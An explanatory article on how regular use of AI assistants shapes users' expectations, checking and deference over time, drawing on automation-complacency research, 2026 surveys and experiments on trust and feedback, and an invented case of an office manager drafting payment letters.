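# How AI Assistants Change Their Users' Expectations and Habits Over Time

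## What does it mean for an assistant to train its user?

An AI assistant is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. People ask it questions, give it drafts to improve and, increasingly, let it carry out whole tasks in other software. Americans use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot the most. In Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 24% reported using an assistant every day, including 4% who reported using one almost constantly.

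People who regularly use a tool learn what it does well, stop double-checking some of its work, and change how they phrase their requests. Some of this learning makes them better at using the tool, but some of it may leave them worse at noticing when the tool is wrong. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because in both cases the person checks less than before.

In the more familiar kind of training, people train the model. A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then refines it in a stage called post-training. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model's parameters to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026)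 attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training.

Training in the other direction, from assistant to user, needs no trainer. Passengers on a punctual bus line learn to arrive two minutes early, although the bus company never set out to teach them that. An assistant's steady behaviour works on its users in the same way:

1. The assistant responds in a regular way. A request for a summary produces a summary, about as long as last time and about as likely to be right.
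2. The user forms an expectation, meaning a prediction of what the assistant will do next. Few users ever put it into words.
3. The expectation decides what the user asks and what the user checks. Someone who expects good translations and bad arithmetic brings the translations and does the sums elsewhere.
4. The result confirms the expectation or corrects it, and the next session starts from there.

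The weak point is the link between steps 3 and 4. A user who does not check an answer will learn that it was wrong only if it causes a visible problem. If the error causes no trouble, or causes it months later, the user counts the answer as another success. Distrust also goes uncorrected without checking. A user who gave up on the assistant's arithmetic two years ago will not find out that it has improved.

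The assistant may be changing too. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) adapt the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of human development to people who use chatbots. They stress that an assistant with a memory adapts to its user, so the chatbot a person uses at interaction 500 is meaningfully different from the one they used at interaction 10, partly because of their own earlier behaviour. The framework is meant to organise research and adds no new measurements, but the point is a good one, and it means that "the assistant responds in a regular way" is already a simplification.

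### One user, a hundred sessions

Four things can change in a user: what they expect, how readily they defer, how much they check and how they ask. An invented case shows how these can change separately. Dorota runs the office of a small roofing firm. For her, a session is one continuous piece of work with the assistant.

In her first session, she wants a reminder letter for a customer whose payment is forty days late. She explains the background in three full sentences, with a "please", and doesn't know what to expect. She reads the draft twice. It includes a threat to charge interest at the legal rate, so she checks the rate on a government website and finds it is correct.

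By the fifteenth session, the user expects the assistant's draft to be a little too polite and four paragraphs long, with an offer of a second version at the end. She also expects certain mistakes. The assistant got the tax on an invoice wrong twice, so she now does the sums in a spreadsheet.

By the thirtieth letter, she has stopped looking up the interest rate. Her *checking*, meaning any effort to find out whether an output is correct before using it, is now only a glance at the names and amounts. This is hardly careless, since none of the thirty letters had a mistake.

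By the fiftieth time, she asks differently. She pastes in the customer's email and types only "reply, firmly". This mostly works, but it leaves out things the assistant would need to know, such as the fact that this customer is the owner's cousin. Researchers have begun to trace shifts like this in chat logs.

Around the eightieth session, a customer disputes a bill. In her first month, Dorota would have decided what was fair and then asked for help with the wording. Now she asks the assistant what to offer and offers what it suggests. This is *deference*, because she adopts the assistant's answer in place of her own judgement. It differs from a missed check because there was no fact to look up, and the step she skipped was forming her own view.

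By the hundredth session, the legal interest rate has changed, but the assistant's draft still has the old one, and Dorota sends the letter. The customer may complain, in which case she starts looking up rates again. But if the customer simply pays, she believes the letter was correct and counts it as the hundredth good one.

The four changes don't have to happen together. A user can check every figure in a report and still let the assistant decide the report's recommendations. Another user may write two-word requests only because they work, without trusting the answers any more than before. So an experiment showing that users check less does not show that they defer more, and short prompts in a log are poor evidence of either.

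### Three meanings of "consistent"

Dorota would call her assistant consistent. She could mean any of three things by that, and they have different effects on her.

An assistant has a steady error rate if it is wrong about as often this month as last. The technical term is constant reliability. Psychologists studied it in cockpit experiments on complacency, comparing automation that failed at a steady rate with automation whose failure rate rose and fell.

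An assistant can also have a steady manner, meaning its tone, layout, length and readiness to agree or object. Users see the manner directly, but they learn the error rate only by checking answers or when a mistake causes trouble. The manner can stay the same while accuracy varies a great deal between kinds of question, so the assistant can state a wrong interest rate as confidently as a right one.

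The remaining sense of sameness is staying the same *after an update*. Developers regularly replace the model while keeping the product's name and interface. Fabes and colleagues list "silent changes" to the model among the things that change a user's experience without the user knowing that anyone has made a decision. An update can be an improvement overall and still hurt a particular user. Suppose the old model made ten errors in a hundred answers, all of them in sums, and the new one makes five, all of them in letters. Dorota does the sums herself and no longer checks the letters, so more errors now reach her customers even though the model makes half as many.

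### Reliance, and when it goes wrong

*Reliance* means acting on an assistant's output, whereas trust is a feeling, and a person can have one without the other. A person's opinion of AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Pew Research Center found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet the youngest adults are the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% of those under 30 expecting it to harm society over the next twenty years, against 37% of those aged 50 and over.

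A *habit* is a response that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision, so frequent use is not always habitual. Dorota has a habit if seeing an overdue invoice is enough to make her open the chat window, but not if she decides each time whether a letter needs the assistant, however often she uses it. The distinction matters because new information changes decisions fairly easily, while a habit can continue after the reasons for it have gone.

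*Over-reliance* means accepting output that one should have rejected or checked. Accepting a wrong answer does not prove over-reliance, because checking takes time and some errors do little harm, and accepting a right answer unread may still have been unwise. Users can also rely on automation too little. In a 1997 paper that Fabes and colleagues summarise, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley treated both as failures, calling reliance on automation beyond its competence "misuse" and neglect of automation that works "disuse".

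Learning to trust a good tool is reasonable. An accountant who redid all of a calculator's sums by hand would waste the client's money. Similarly, a user is right to stop checking train times after an assistant has given them correctly two hundred times in a row.

Ideally, a user's reliance on an assistant is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. The match has to hold for each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about grammar and 65% of the time about employment law, and a user asks equally often about each. A user who accepts 80% of its answers in both areas matches its average accuracy, but trusts it too little on grammar and too much on law. Calibration also has to keep up as the assistant changes. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See emphasised that trust evolves with experience.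 Users can only adjust their trust correctly if they notice some of the assistant's errors.

Two older terms come from research on pilots and other operators of automated systems. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures, as Dorota would be doing if she let the assistant work through the firm's inbox while she was on the phone and never checked what it had sent. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence oneself. Dorota would show this bias if she took the completion date from the assistant's summary even though the signed contract was on her desk.

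Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model built around attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so it has less to do with laziness than the word suggests. These conditions are much like those in which people use an assistant at work, with the chat in one window and the rest of the job in the others.

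### What the different kinds of study can show

In a single-session experiment, people visit a laboratory or website once and are randomly assigned a version of an assistant. The researchers write the tasks and know the right answers, so they can plant a mistake, called a seeded error, and count how many people catch it. This is the clearest way to establish a cause, but an hour is too short to form a habit. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed that people respond politely to a polite computer, and a lot of later work builds on theirs. Fabes and colleagues point out that such experiments typically involved one encounter with a machine that followed fixed rules.

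Randomised studies over days or weeks come closer to observing the loop. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Some talked with a model that had no memory of earlier conversations, some with one that received summaries of them, and the rest with one that had a profile drawn from a questionnaire. The researchers found that changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation.

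That suggests the loop can operate within a week, but the evidence is weaker than "randomised" implies. The study randomly assigned people to different versions of the model, but it had no group that went without one. The finding about exposure therefore rests on comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones, and the daily change of topic or growing used to the questionnaire could explain part of it. The analysis also excluded anyone who missed a session, which removes people who tire of an assistant quickly. Longer trials exist, including one that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran for four weeks in 2025, but four weeks is still far short of the year or more over which someone like Dorota settles into a routine.

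Usage logs cover such stretches of time, and they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data from individual accounts and reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, as time goes on. But logs only record what happens in the chat. If Dorota looks up the interest rate in another tab, the log doesn't show it, and it rarely contains the correct answer needed to tell whether she was wrong to accept the assistant's. People who gave up on the assistant also drop out of the later months, so satisfied people are overrepresented among the experienced users in a log.

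Surveys can show how people see their own behaviour, which logs miss. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US adults in which 39% of users felt they were growing overly dependent on assistants for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt lazy, or felt they were taking easy shortcuts, at least some of the time. The poll measured how users felt about their reliance, but a user can feel lazy about taking a sound shortcut, and someone whose judgement has lapsed may not notice.

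Even simple counts of AI use depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Pew put daily use at 24% in February 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos that put use on at least six days a week at 8% in March and 19% in August. The March figure is a third of the February one, which growth cannot explain, so the difference must come from the questions or the samples. Rainie and Anderson's finding that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week is also hard to reconcile with the 49% who told Pew three months earlier that they ever use a chatbot.

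## Why does a steady record of good answers make people check less?

Dorota, the office manager at the roofing firm, stopped looking up the interest rate after thirty correct letters. Airlines and factories had a more dangerous version of this problem decades earlier, when engineers automated the routine work and left people to watch for the rare fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them, because the operators are still responsible for the abnormal conditions. She noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

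### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that a machine's record changes how people watch it. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they had to keep a drifting marker on target, manage the fuel and watch a set of engine gauges for malfunctions. A computer routine detected and dealt with most malfunctions, but participants had to notice and handle any it missed.

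For some people, the researchers set the routine to catch a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or just over half. For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. People whose routine had a constant rate noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine alternated noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, with no steering or fuel to manage. They caught about 97% of the malfunctions the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. So participants could do the job almost perfectly when they gave the gauges their full attention. They missed failures when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

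People became complacent even when the automation worked poorly. The 33% figure includes people whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions, so they had plenty of failures to learn from. That is odd if complacency is trust that a machine has earned by working well.

Parasuraman and colleagues set out to test one possible explanation, which the social psychologist Ellen Langer called *premature cognitive commitment*. Langer proposed that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it in a given setting. If every later encounter goes the same way, nothing prompts them to reconsider, and they keep acting on that view after it has stopped being true. On this theory, automation that performs consistently should make people complacent, while automation whose performance varies should keep them from settling on a view.

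The results matched the theory's prediction, but other explanations also fit. The researchers counted missed malfunctions and did not directly measure what participants had committed to. Participants whose automation changed in reliability also had ten good minutes followed by ten bad ones, and such a sharp contrast might make anyone check the gauges again, whatever they believed about the machine.

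Langer's theory also treats the lapse as a kind of mindlessness. Grier and co-authors (2003) disputed this for vigilance, the ability to keep watch for rare signals. People find vigilance tasks tedious, but they also rate them as demanding on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload. If watching takes effort, a person who watches less may be saving that effort for the steering and fuel tasks.

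### A single failure in a long clean run

Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is too unreliable to represent a modern autopilot, or an assistant that answers easy questions. In a 1996 experiment, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session. People who had several tasks missed that failure more often than people with one simple monitoring task, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. In a similar test by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), participants got worse at catching a single failure as they gained experience over three sessions. Bailey and Scerbo also found that people trusted the system more and monitored it less as its reliability rose, so the level of reliability matters as well as its steadiness.

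The *first-failure effect* is an especially poor response to the first breakdown of a system that has worked perfectly until then. After that breakdown, people watch more closely and handle later ones better. The effect has appeared clearly in some replication experiments and weakly or not at all in others. It is hard to study because each participant can have only one first failure. An experimenter therefore gets a single yes or no from each person and needs many participants to tell an effect from chance.

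*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency among experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Pilots have shown this complacency in simulations like the 1993 one. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced air traffic controllers were better at spotting a coming conflict between two aircraft without an aid than with one that failed to warn them. Professionals can become good at their jobs over thousands of uneventful hours and still get very little practice at catching the automation's mistakes.

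An aid can also steer people's attention to the wrong place. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control with two layers of help. One layer highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the second took over more of the task. Having both could help when only the second layer failed. But when the highlighting failed too, participants missed more of the second layer's failures, which suggests they had relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. A user who checks only the figures that an assistant has flagged as uncertain runs the same risk of missing errors it didn't flag.

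The link between how much a person says they trust a system and how closely they monitor it has been weak, although Bailey and Scerbo found that trust and monitoring moved in opposite directions as reliability changed. The weak link may be partly due to the questions people are asked. A review by MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, describes a 20-item scale of "complacency potential" that its developers tied to premature cognitive commitment and tested on 139 undergraduates, then on another 175. One item states that cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers. A person can agree completely with that and still watch a gauge closely if they have nothing else to do.

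### Where the attention goes

In Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model, how much attention a person gives an automated task depends on their trust in the system, their general tendency towards complacency, the system's record and how much other work they have. Someone doing three tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine is already doing. They rely on the machine more the next time if nothing visibly goes wrong, and less if they notice a failure.

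People can look at something without paying attention to it. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre, where participants were already looking in order to steer. People with constant automation still did badly. The model explains automation bias in the same way. A person may look straight at evidence that contradicts the machine's advice and take in too little of it to object. Dorota could open the signed contract, see the completion date and go back to the assistant's summary without noticing that it gives a different date.

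This makes it hard to persuade people to keep checking. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and it affected both teams and individuals, so asking a colleague to read the letter too may not catch its errors. Changing the work itself has been more effective. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that shifting a task back and forth between person and machine improved monitoring.

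### Is it a mistake to watch a reliable machine less?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency as experiments had measured it. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in *Complacency*, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when poor system design may be at fault. They argued that because nobody can watch every display all the time, a sensible operator looks most often at the displays most likely to show trouble and only occasionally at one that almost never fails. Some failures will happen between looks, so even an ideal operator will miss a few. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter has to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal one would have.

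Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which way had the lowest penalty. The result was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the calculation to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But these people became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

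That result partly supports both sides, and it doesn't settle how much reliability should matter elsewhere. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) models how people search for information when a computer's recommendation may rest on a bad analysis, and concludes that it does make sense to adapt one's strategy to how reliable the information is. The best amount of monitoring seems to depend on the task and on what the modeller counts as a cost.

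Moray and Inagaki are right about what a detection rate can prove. Their argument is strongest for automation that rarely fails, such as an assistant that gets train times right. It is much less persuasive for the people in the 1993 study, whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions, because an ideal operator would surely have watched it closely.

### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to a single answer from an assistant. A check pays for itself when

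p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the answer contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is what a check saves on average. Suppose that a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors.

| Chance of error | Loss if the error gets through | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
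|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| 0.005 | 60 minutes | 0.24 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| 0.005 | 2,000 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |

Only the assistant's accuracy changes between the first two rows, and a user is right to stop checking as it improves. When a mistake would waste an hour, the break-even point for checking is one error in sixteen answers. In the third row the assistant is as accurate as in the second, but a mistake now wastes more than 33 hours of work, so checking is worthwhile again. At that accuracy, checking breaks even when a mistake would waste twelve and a half hours.

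People learn about *p* from using an assistant, but they learn almost nothing about *L*, which depends on what they are about to do with the answer. After a long run of correct letters, they form a habit of skipping the check. The next overdue invoice triggers that habit whether the customer owes a small sum or has already hired a lawyer, because the two letters look alike on the screen.

Suppose that Dorota sends a hundred letters, and one letter in 200 contains an error. An error would lose her an hour in 95 of the letters and 2,000 minutes in the other five. If she checks nothing, she loses 78.5 minutes on average. If she checks everything, she spends 300 minutes checking and still loses about 16 to errors she overlooks. If she checks only the five important letters, she loses 53.5 minutes in total, including the time spent checking. Never checking is therefore far better for her than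 checking everything, which is one reason the habit feels right. She won't learn the better option from experience either, because an error in an important letter comes up only about once in every 4,000 letters she sends, and she may never send that many.

Aerossurance, citing the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a similar case involving a team of British railway workers near Doncaster in May 2015. The team walked back from a work site in the morning while trains were still running, without incident. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. Their safe walk that morning was weak evidence that a rare but fatal danger was absent.

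A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the stakes don't change. If the assistant's true error rate were one in sixteen, the break-even point for an ordinary letter, Dorota would still see thirty correct letters in a row about 14% of the time. For important letters the break-even rate is about one in 533, and at that rate she would see such a run about 94% of the time. Thirty correct letters are therefore reasonable grounds for relaxing about ordinary letters but not about important ones. Only letters that she properly checked should count towards the thirty. Checking can also reveal that the error rate has changed, for example after an update, a benefit the formula leaves out.

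### Choosing when to check an agent

Users of an agent, an assistant that carries out a task in many steps, also have to decide when to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Most agents leave checking to the end, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. They could have interrupted earlier, but most said they were unsure when to look, and one said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task oneself. When something had gone wrong, participants usually *confirmed* that the result was wrong, went back through the steps to *diagnose* the first error, told the agent how to *correct* it and waited for it to *redo* the rest.

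The researchers turned this sequence into a calculation of the user's time. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and in their model a mistake spoils everything after it. For each place where the agent could stop and ask, they added up:

- the time to confirm the work so far;
- the chance that all of it is right, multiplied by the expected time for the remaining steps;
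- for each step where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish from that point.

Frequent stops waste time on confirmation, but with too few, each error takes longer to find and more work has to be redone. The computer starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the set of stops with the lowest expected total time.

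Zhou and colleagues then tested these stops on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled stops cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from errors early in the task, where the stops saved about 29% of the time. When the error came late, the stops made the task 4.5% slower. The researchers had put an error into the runs they compared, so the result overstates the saving for an agent that often finishes without one. They also set the agent's accuracy at 87.5% to 93% per step, to match the agents of 2025. The same calculation gives fewer stops for a more accurate agent.

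Fewer stops are not always what a user needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of an agent's accuracy as it succeeds or fails, so that a good record leads to less frequent checks. But their calculation counts only the time needed to redo a step, not the money lost on a wrong flight or the harm done by an email to the wrong person. Like Dorota, an agent using this method would therefore check less often as errors became rare, whatever was at stake. The researchers recognise the problem and propose counting other losses too, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

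The participants were better at judging a task's stakes than the agent's accuracy. One wanted more checks for a complex task like planning a trip than for adding groceries to a basket, which is sensible if a ruined trip is worse than a wrong grocery item. But many participants also thought the shopping task was trivial and expected it to need few checks, even though the agent often failed at it. A task's difficulty for a person was a poor guide to how often the agent would fail at it.

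### From the gauges to the chat window

Most people come closest to the conditions of the 1993 experiment when they supervise an agent. While the agent works for a few minutes, the user turns to something else and can miss an error. The same can happen to someone who approves AI-written code between other tasks. Ordinary chat also competes with other tasks for the user's attention, so the evidence about divided attention applies to it fairly directly.

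The finding about steadiness applies less directly to assistants. In the cockpit simulation, the routine's error rate was constant, whereas an assistant may be steady only in its manner. A steady manner could plausibly dull attention as the steady error rate did, but the experiments did not test that.

Errors in a conversation are also harder to see. Malfunctions that the routine missed were visible on the gauges, so people with no other task caught about 97%. But an out-of-date interest rate looks just like a current one. Dorota could read the letter three times with full attention and still send the wrong figure, because she can find the error only by looking outside the letter. In the calculation, rereading the letter has a *d* close to zero, and a check that works has a higher *c*. Having no other tasks would therefore help her much less than it helped the people watching gauges.

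She does have more time than the people in the simulation did. An engine fault needs a response within seconds, but a draft letter can wait, so she can save the important letters and check them when the office is quiet. She also chooses what to ask, whereas they had to handle whatever malfunctions the experimenters scheduled.

The time scales also differ greatly. The gap in 1993 opened within about 20 minutes of continuous work, among people who had been told to watch for failures. Dorota's hundred sessions stretch over months, with weekends in between, and nobody has told her to watch for anything. Bailey and Scerbo's three-session experiment is the closest of these to her situation, and its participants got worse from one session to the next.

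## Do people learn from experience how far to trust an assistant?

A person could use an assistant for a hundred sessions and still have little idea how often it is wrong, because its wrong answers usually look just like its right ones.

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers tested whether people can learn with practice how far to trust an assistant. Most can if someone tells them the correct answer after each decision, which is called *ground-truth feedback*. Without it, they seem to learn very little.

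### Five conversations with an adviser

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026). Participants first answered 30 questions, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and participants got about half right, the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, usually for about a minute each, and answered those five again.

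The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. It argued for the correct answer in all, two or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers counted how many switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% sided with the assistant that had always been right, 80% with the one that had been right half the time and 61% with the one that had always been wrong. So the students learned, but most still sided with an assistant after seeing it get all four previous answers wrong. In the second experiment, which was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

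Those students were discussing a question they had been very unsure about, so they had little reason to hold out. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Of the 420 students, 203 talked with the assistant, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. Jones and colleagues decided at random who would see the correct answers. This table shows how many of the students who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer:

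| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference.

Feedback protected students from the bad assistant, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. After four confirmed successes, the good assistant persuaded two-thirds of them to give up an answer they had been almost certain of. Trusting it was reasonable, since it had been right every time until then. The cockpit experiments had the same problem when a single failure followed a long run without errors. Accurate feedback about the past doesn't reveal which answer will be the first wrong one.

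For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and had some of them act as advisers in place of the AI. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with a human adviser in 65%. A perfect record also raised agreement more for the AI than for human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% sided with an AI that had always been right and 55% with one that had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. But the human advisers were strangers who had been given an answer to defend, often on a subject they knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an assistant compares with a knowledgeable colleague.

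### Does trust only go down?

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 83% of people sided with the AI the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. They conclude that trust in these assistants is "lost rather than gained".

The evidence that trust starts high is good, but the evidence that it doesn't rise is weaker. In the first experiment, agreement with the reliable assistant rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations. In the fourth experiment, the planned comparison found no significant rise, but the AI argued for the truth more often at the start than at the end, which could have hidden a rise. Among conversations where the AI was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised agreement from 74% to 90%.

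A simple learning rule can explain why errors have more effect than successes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a version of it to model how people adjust to an AI. Simplified, it is

change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is the chance the person gave it of being right. Suppose that someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. A right answer gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while a wrong one gives 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. With the same learning rate for both, an error moves trust four times as far as a success. If the person never finds out whether the answer was right, there is no outcome to put into the rule, and trust stays where it was.

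With feedback, people can learn a lot in a few minutes about how far to trust an AI. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge the AI only by its stated confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they learned whether the AI had been right. When the AI was overconfident, their success at telling its right answers from its wrong ones rose from 55% to 87%. The group whose AI was right more often when it was less confident did worse, and 44% of them never really learned that pattern.

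Other people seem to ignore feedback even when they get it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 rounds, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating didn't change. But ratings were more likely to change when the result was a surprise, as the learning rule would suggest. People may also have rounded off small changes, and Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating does not prove that someone learned nothing.

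### Asking before thinking

Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had committed to an answer before talking to the assistant. In ordinary use, people often ask first. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven questions from a test in which each question is designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

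Some participants could consult ChatGPT next to each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first study, of 359 people, those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a chosen task to a tool such as a calculator.

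The 79.8% figure makes surrender look more common than the study can show. The wrong advice was always the mistake that people tend to make anyway, and participants without the AI got just 45.8% of the questions right. Some of those who followed the wrong advice may have thought about the question and reached the same answer. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants with access to the AI got 71.0% right when its advice was right, about 25 percentage points more than those without it, and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, about 14 points fewer.

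Together, those results mean that access to an assistant that was wrong half the time raised scores slightly, to about 51%, but raised confidence much more, from 65% to 77%. Participants received no feedback, and those who got more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

In a later study of 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them feedback after every question, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. These participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious.

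It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from learning about the assistant, because the same people received both the money and the feedback. Accuracy also rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one question each participant answered without the AI, which suggests people simply tried harder. The errors were also random, so feedback could teach people that the assistant was unreliable but not when to expect a mistake.

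### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise they don't know something can look it up or put off the decision. An assistant that always has an answer may make that less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that almost always answered these questions incorrectly.

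In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. They had little reason to decline, because a wrong guess cost them nothing. The later experiments are more informative because some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these, with a reminder of the payments next to every question, people declined 41% of the time without the AI and 8% with it. They answered 27% of the questions correctly without the AI and 16% with it. On those figures, people lost about half a cent per question without the AI and about six cents with it.

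Paying participants made them more careful. They asked the AI for help less often, declined to answer somewhat more often and got more answers right than unpaid participants who had the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI affects people's willingness to hold back, not their ability to. But when the advice appeared unasked, as in many search engines, unpaid participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI.

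Because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, the results don't show how often assistants mislead people. Leading models of the time often answered most of the same questions correctly. If an assistant is usually right about a subject, it makes sense for people who have it to say "I don't know" less often. The experiments haven't tested whether people would go back to saying "I don't know" on subjects where the assistant is usually wrong.

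### Which tasks supply the correct answer?

Everyday use rarely provides feedback as clear as in these experiments. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People mostly ask about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice can take months to appear, and they depend on many other things too. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer. Still, some tasks do show the user when an answer was wrong:

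| Task | How the user finds out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The program fails to run or fails a test | A security flaw, or a case nobody tested |
| Looking up a train | The train isn't there | An earlier train |
| Adding up accounts | The total doesn't match the bank statement | An expense in the wrong category |
| Improving a job application | A rejection arrives weeks later | Whether the advice had anything to do with it |
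| Settling a quarrel | Usually never | How other advice would have turned out |

Dorota's experience fits this pattern. She noticed the assistant's tax mistakes, but she has no such evidence about the settlements it suggests. If a customer accepts an offer, she can't tell whether a smaller one would have worked.

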